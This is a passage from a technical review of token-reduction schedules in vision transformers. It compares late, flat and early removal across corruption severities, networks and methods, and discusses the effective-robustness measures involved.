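Most methods that need no training use a flat schedule, which removes the same number of tokens in every layer. Cha and colleagues instead let the number grow with depth. In a network with L layers, layer ℓ removes

r(ℓ) = R · (ℓ/L)^γ / Σ (k/L)^γ

tokens, where the sum runs over all layers k from 1 to L. R is the total number to remove, and γ controls how strongly removal concentrates in later layers. The schedule is flat if γ is 0. Cha and colleagues use γ = 2 by default, so each layer's share is proportional to the square of its position. With R = 192 and 12 layers, layer 2 removes 1 token, layer 6 removes 11 and layer 11 removes 36. The formula assigns 42 to the last layer, but ToMe can merge at most half of the tokens present, which limits it to about 23.

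A fair comparison has to hold compute constant, and late removals save less of it. Removing a token in layer ℓ spares the feed-forward network of that layer and the whole of every later layer. Measured in layers of work for one token, the saving is roughly

S(ℓ) = L − ℓ + 0.61

Removing a token in layer 1 of a 12-layer network therefore saves 11.61 units, and removing one in layer 12 saves 0.61. The flat schedule, with 8 removals per layer, saves 587 units in total. The late schedule saves about 611, but it must remove nearly twice as many tokens. Cha and colleagues always rounded the late schedule's budget so that it used no more compute than the flat one. Both schedules took 54.6 milliseconds to process 64 images.

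They included a control that reverses the schedule and removes most tokens early.

| Schedule | Tokens removed | Compute (billions of operations) | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 4.25 | 39.40% |
| Early | 60 | 3.29 | 37.12% |
| Flat | 96 | 3.20 | 37.99% |
| Late | about 173 | 3.15 | 39.16% |

Of the three schedules, the early one keeps the most tokens and uses the most compute but is the least accurate. The late schedule keeps the fewest tokens, yet it recovers 1.17 of the 1.41 points that flat removal loses. So neither the number of tokens kept nor the compute used can explain the ranking.

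The next table compares losses at severity 5 for a range of removal rates. Each late schedule uses no more compute than the flat schedule in the same row.

| Tokens removed per layer, flat schedule | Compute saved by the late schedule | Loss, flat | Loss, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 21% | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 26% | 1.41 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 32% | 1.99 | 0.74 |
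| 12 | 37% | 2.73 | 1.63 |

Late removal almost eliminates the loss at low rates but recovers only 40% of it at the highest rate. The exact shape of the schedule matters little. Removing 2 tokens in each of the first six layers and 30 in each later layer raised accuracy by 1.18 points over the flat schedule, about as much as the power-law schedule did.

### Whether the schedule moves a model off the line

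The late schedule raises accuracy by only 0.28 points on clean images, and the gain increases with every level of corruption. The last column compares the gains on the probit scale.

| Severity | Flat | Late | Gain in points | Probit gain, as a multiple of the clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.40% | 79.68% | 0.28 | 1 |
| 1 | 70.52% | 71.04% | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 64.33% | 64.99% | 0.66 | 1.8 |
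| 3 | 59.06% | 59.89% | 0.83 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 50.06% | 51.12% | 1.06 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 37.99% | 39.16% | 1.17 | 3.1 |

Changing the schedule at equal compute therefore alters shifted accuracy much more than clean accuracy. Cha and colleagues conclude that the late schedule improves robustness specifically, rather than accuracy in general. But if the reference line is steep, a small gain in clean accuracy would also come with a large gain under corruption, and the line for DeiT models seems to get steeper as corruption gets worse.

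At severity 5, the rough probit slope of 2.3 between DeiT-S and DeiT-B predicts a gain of 0.9 points from the clean improvement alone, which leaves 0.3 points unexplained. A slope of 1 would leave 0.8. Both figures suggest that the late schedule raises effective robustness, but the evidence is weak. If the two schedules differ in correctness on 4% of the clean images, the clean gain has a standard error of 0.09 points. A clean gain one standard error larger, 0.37 points instead of 0.28, would put both schedules on a line with a slope of 2.3.

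These results show that a clean test can greatly understate the effect of a design choice, but not that it would lead a team to the wrong one. DiffRate, an earlier method, uses only clean labelled images to learn how many tokens to remove in each layer. When Cha and colleagues ran it on DeiT-S, it placed 57% of the removals in the last three layers, almost the same share as the power law. The learned schedule was the most robust of the three compared in DiffRate's own implementation, scoring 36.8% at severity 5, against 36.3% for the power law and 34.3% for flat removal.

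### Why early removal does more damage

To measure the damage from each layer separately, Cha and colleagues removed 16 tokens in one layer of DeiT-S and none anywhere else. They then calculated the distortion of the network's output:

D(ℓ) = average of ‖f_ℓ(x) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Here f(x) is the list of class scores from the intact network for image x, and f_ℓ(x) is the list after token removal in layer ℓ. The tests covered five reduction methods under four corruptions. In all 20 combinations, the average distortion was at least six times as large for token removal in the first four layers as in the last four. For ToMe under Gaussian noise, it was 31.5 times as large.

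A second experiment kept all the tokens and, after a given layer, added a random disturbance to each patch token, one tenth the length of that token's vector. It then measured the relative change in the final class token. The amplification is this change divided by 0.1. On clean images, it averaged 0.60 for the first four layers and 0.25 for the last four. Under corruption, the average for the first four layers rose to between 0.74 and 0.92, while the average for the last four fell slightly.

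A disturbance passes through all the remaining layers, and each can enlarge it. If corruption made every layer enlarge disturbances by 4% more than before, a disturbance after layer 1 would end up 54% larger, while one after layer 11 would end up only 4% larger. This helps to explain why corruption makes early removal worse, although amplification falls in the late layers, so the effect isn't uniform.

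Early removals also save more compute, so we should compare layers by distortion per unit of compute saved, D(ℓ)/S(ℓ). This ratio was about 11 times as high in layer 1 as in layer 11 on clean images, and 13 times as high under Gaussian noise. By this measure, late removal has nearly the same advantage on clean images as on noisy ones, yet it improves accuracy four times as much under severe corruption as on clean images.

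Smaller margins probably explain much of the difference, as they did for Cha, Kwon and Lee's quantized networks. When corruption brings the top two class scores closer together, the same distortion changes more answers, whether or not the network stays on the reference line.

Removing tokens in the last layer of DeiT-S can't change the prediction, because the class token has already collected information from the patches by the time ToMe merges them. This doesn't explain the late schedule's advantage, which was still 1.15 points at severity 5 when removal in the last layer was disabled for both schedules.

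Removing tokens as late as possible isn't best either, because each layer has only so many similar tokens, and forcing too many merges in one layer combines tokens that differ. As the removal rate rose from 2 to 12 per layer, the best value of γ fell from about 3 to 1.5, which spreads removal over more layers.

### The oracle test

Corruption might also cause losses by making ToMe merge the wrong tokens. To test this, Cha and colleagues recorded which tokens ToMe merged in each clean image and made it repeat those merges in the corrupted version. This isn't possible in deployment, where the clean image is unavailable, but it shows how much ToMe could gain from better merge decisions.

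With 8 removals per layer, applying the clean image's merges to the corrupted image raised accuracy at severity 5 by 0.80 points, while the late schedule raised it by 1.17. The late schedule also did better at the three other rates tested. Poor matching matters, since correcting it recovered more than half of the loss, but where tokens are removed matters more. The clean image's merges may not be the best ones for the corrupted image, so a better matching rule could recover more than this test did.

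Late removal is more accurate overall than flat removal because it preserves more of the intact network's correct answers. Flat removal made 8.5% of those answers wrong, compared with 3.9% for late removal. On images that the intact network misclassified, late removal was slightly less likely than flat removal to produce a correct answer.

### Other reducers, networks and shifts

The late schedule helped all five reduction methods that Cha and colleagues tested. The table shows results for DeiT-S at corruption severity 5, with compute matched to that of removing 8 tokens at every layer.

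| Method | How it reduces tokens | Flat | Late | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMe | Merges similar pairs | 37.99% | 39.16% | 1.17 |
| ATC | Groups tokens into clusters | 37.55% | 38.65% | 1.10 |
| PiToMe | Merges pairs after ordering them by an energy score | 37.67% | 37.90% | 0.23 |
| EViT | Keeps the tokens with most attention from the class token | 35.98% | 38.50% | 2.52 |
| ATS | Samples important tokens | 33.92% | 34.88% | 0.96 |

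The choice of method can matter more than the schedule. ATS with the late schedule is still less accurate than any of the other four methods with the flat schedule.

Removing tokens late with ToMe raised accuracy at severity 5 by 1.12 to 1.80 points across nine networks, including CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. The gain was largest for the most accurate network, a 24-layer ViT-L. Accuracy rose less on corrupted videos (0.62 points) and on questions about corrupted images (0.24 points).

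Late removal also raises the accuracy of DeiT-S under natural shifts. The gain on ImageNet-V2 is 0.38 points. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 0.31 from the clean gain of 0.28, so the result gives no sign of a change in effective robustness. The gains on ImageNet-R and on sketches are 0.31 and 0.28 points, about as large as the clean gain. The gain on ImageNet-A is 1.67 points, which is less than the clean gain would predict, because ordinary models above the level of a ResNet-50 gain at least 8 points on ImageNet-A for each clean point, or more than 2 points for a clean gain of 0.28.

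Three of the five networks tested on ImageNet-A were more accurate with late token reduction than with all their tokens.

| Network | All tokens | Late reduction |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 18.68% | 19.73% |
| CLIP ViT-B | 47.31% | 48.13% |
| ViT-B | 49.67% | 49.83% |

The ViT-B difference is only 12 of the 7,500 images and could easily be chance. The DeiT-S difference is about 79 images. Since reduction slightly lowers the clean accuracy of DeiT-S, a rising line would predict a loss on ImageNet-A, so this network seems to have moved above the line. Yang reports a similar case, in which CATIS raised ViT-Large's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 43.27% to 43.65% while lowering its clean accuracy by 2.6 points. This may be because many images in ImageNet-A contain distracting material and the network does better with less of it, but neither group tested that explanation.

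The closest to a matched comparison comes from Cha and colleagues, who fine-tuned five networks on photographs from DomainNet, a collection of images of objects in several visual styles, and tested them on held-out photographs and other styles. On the photographs, the two removal schedules differed by at most 0.24 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On paintings, late removal was significantly better for all five networks, by 0.46 to 0.90 points. Its advantage was weaker on sketches and clip art, and for DeiT-S it did very slightly worse than the other schedule on both.

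This is better evidence than the ImageNet-C results that the schedule can change effective robustness, but the photograph set has only 6,962 images. The networks score about 93% on it, where a difference of 0.2 points is as large on the probit scale as half a point at 70%. A clean gain too small to detect could therefore explain much of the gain on paintings.

### Stability under mild changes

A method that drops some tokens and merges others gave more favourable results. *Prune-and-Merge* (Vatsal, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) applied it to trained vision transformers without retraining them. In layers 3, 6 and 9, the method selects tokens to keep and combines the rest into one, as EViT does, then merges similar tokens, as ToMe does. The tests used 100 ImageNet classes and three mild image changes: rotation, altered colours and a horizontal flip.

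Vatsal and colleagues introduce two measures. The relative accuracy drop compares the share of accuracy that each model keeps after a change T:

RAD = (changed accuracy ÷ original accuracy, full model) − (changed accuracy ÷ original accuracy, reduced model)

A positive value means the reduced model keeps a smaller share. The prediction flip rate is the proportion of images for which a model's answer changes when the image changes, whether or not either answer is correct. The table compares a full ViT-Base with reduced versions. The keep rate is the share of tokens that remain after each of the three reductions.

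| Keep rate | Original accuracy | RAD | Flip rate under rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 95.52% | | 4.7% |
| 0.9 | 95.36% | −0.001 | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 95.20% | 0.001 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 93.62% | 0.009 | 9.4% |
| 0.25 | 71.16% | 0.045 | 45.3% |

At a keep rate of 0.7, the method saves a third of the compute with almost no loss of stability. Instability rises sharply at a keep rate of 0.25, where only about 3 of the 196 patch tokens remain after all three rounds of token reduction. The smaller ViT-Tiny is less stable throughout.

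For DeiT-S on ImageNet-C at severity 5, RAD is 0.015 with the flat schedule and 0.002 with the late one, using the uncompressed clean accuracy of 79.85% from Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues. The flat schedule's RAD is much larger than Prune-and-Merge's at a keep rate of 0.7, even though ToMe saves less compute. But ImageNet-C at severity 5 halves the accuracy of DeiT-S, whereas flipping an image changes only about 1% of the full ViT-Base's predictions. The favourable results therefore don't conflict with large losses under severe corruption.

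They also give little reason to expect Prune-and-Merge to avoid those losses. At a keep rate of 0.7, it removes about 59 tokens in layer 3, 41 in layer 6 and 29 in layer 9. It therefore removes most of them in the first half of the network, where removal did the most damage in the experiments with DeiT-S.

Both measures are limited as evidence of robustness. Like the other relative measures of accuracy, RAD ignores the slope of the reference line. A model can have a low flip rate and poor accuracy, since a model that always gives the same answer never flips. The flip rate measures only whether the predicted class is consistent, though Vatsal and colleagues interpret a change in it as a sign of hallucination.

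### When fewer tokens help CLIP

Removing tokens can improve accuracy on new data. In *Is Less More?* (2025), Wang, Gong and colleagues tested CLIP, without fine-tuning, on ten datasets, including pets, flowers, aircraft and satellite images. They suggest that background patches can move an image's representation away from that of the text describing its class, so removing those patches might improve the match.

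| Method | Average accuracy, keep rate 0.9 | Average accuracy, keep rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| EViT | 65.17% | 62.02% |
| ToMe | 64.88% | 60.33% |
| ATS | 61.63% | 48.74% |
| Token condensation | 68.69% | 64.46% |

CLIP with all its tokens averages 64.59%. Plain EViT and ToMe average slightly more at the higher keep rate and less at the lower one. The effect varies widely between datasets. At a keep rate of 0.9, EViT gained 3.3 points on flowers but lost 2.0 on satellite images.

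Token condensation, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, stores class tokens from earlier test images that CLIP classified confidently. It uses them to decide which patches to drop or merge, and to correct the class scores of later images. About half of its total gain at a keep rate of 0.9 comes from satellite images, where accuracy rises from 50.42% to 70.43%. Since plain EViT lowers accuracy on that dataset, most of the rise probably comes from the stored tokens and the corrected scores.

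These ten datasets also have different labels and no common clean counterpart, so the results can't be used to place CLIP above or below a reference line. When Wang and colleagues tested plain EViT on a corrupted version of CIFAR-100, it lost accuracy in 13 of 15 combinations of corruption and severity.

*Neutralizing Token Aggregation via Information Augmentation for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) studies token reduction in test-time adaptation, which updates a model on unlabelled test images as it classifies them. The paper argues that combining tokens loses information that later steps can't restore, and its method compensates by learning an addition to the class token. Wang and colleagues' findings are still compatible with this, because some of the lost information may be background that distracts the model.

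Late removal is another way to limit the loss. Cha and colleagues combined it with six adaptation methods on two networks, and it beat flat removal in all twelve cases. The largest gain was 3.57 points, mostly from two corruptions on which the adaptation method had nearly failed with flat removal. With the strongest method on ViT-B, late removal scored 64.81%, compared with 63.53% for flat removal and 65.41% with all tokens.

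### Small losses and the collapse threshold

These findings don't necessarily contradict Yang's claim that accuracy collapses at the same removal rate on clean and shifted data, because Yang counts a collapse only when accuracy falls by more than 5 points. Even with 12 removals per layer, flat reduction lowers DeiT-S's accuracy by only 2.73 points at severity 5, so by Yang's definition accuracy hasn't collapsed on either clean or corrupted images. A network could reach a 5-point loss at the same removal rate on both kinds of data even if its losses at lower rates were very different, although Yang's results don't establish that the threshold is the same.

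Below the threshold, Yang's results show that the loss in clean accuracy understates the loss under corruption for some networks but not others. DINOv3 loses far more accuracy under corruption than on clean images, in line with Cha and colleagues' findings. On ViT-Small and ViT-Base, however, removing 13 tokens per layer with ToMe lowers accuracy by more points on clean images than on ImageNet-C.

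Yang suggests removing more tokens in early layers, because noise changes the similarity rankings less there than in deep layers. But in Cha and colleagues' experiments on DeiT-S, early removal was the worst schedule at both rates tested. This may be because ranking errors in deep layers, even if more common, have fewer layers left in which to grow.

Yang's recurrence leaves out this kind of growth. If the removal count r_ℓ varies between layers and the other constants stay the same, the final damage is

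(ε₀/α) · [(1 + αδr₁)(1 + αδr₂) … (1 + αδr_L) − 1]

The order of the factors does not matter, so a schedule and its mirror image would do equal damage. With αδ = 0.02, the early, flat and late schedules for DeiT-S would do damage of about 2, 5 and 16 in units of ε₀/α, mainly because they remove different numbers of tokens. The measured losses are in the opposite order, at 2.28, 1.41 and 0.24 points. In the recurrence, existing damage grows only when a later layer removes more tokens. The amplification experiment shows that a disturbance can also grow by passing through more layers.

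Neither group compared early and late removal at rates where accuracy collapses. Late removal may help less there, because schedules that strongly concentrate removal run out of similar tokens to merge. DeiT-S already did better with γ = 1 than with γ = 1.5 on images with severe Gaussian noise, at the same compute as a flat schedule that removes 14 tokens per layer.
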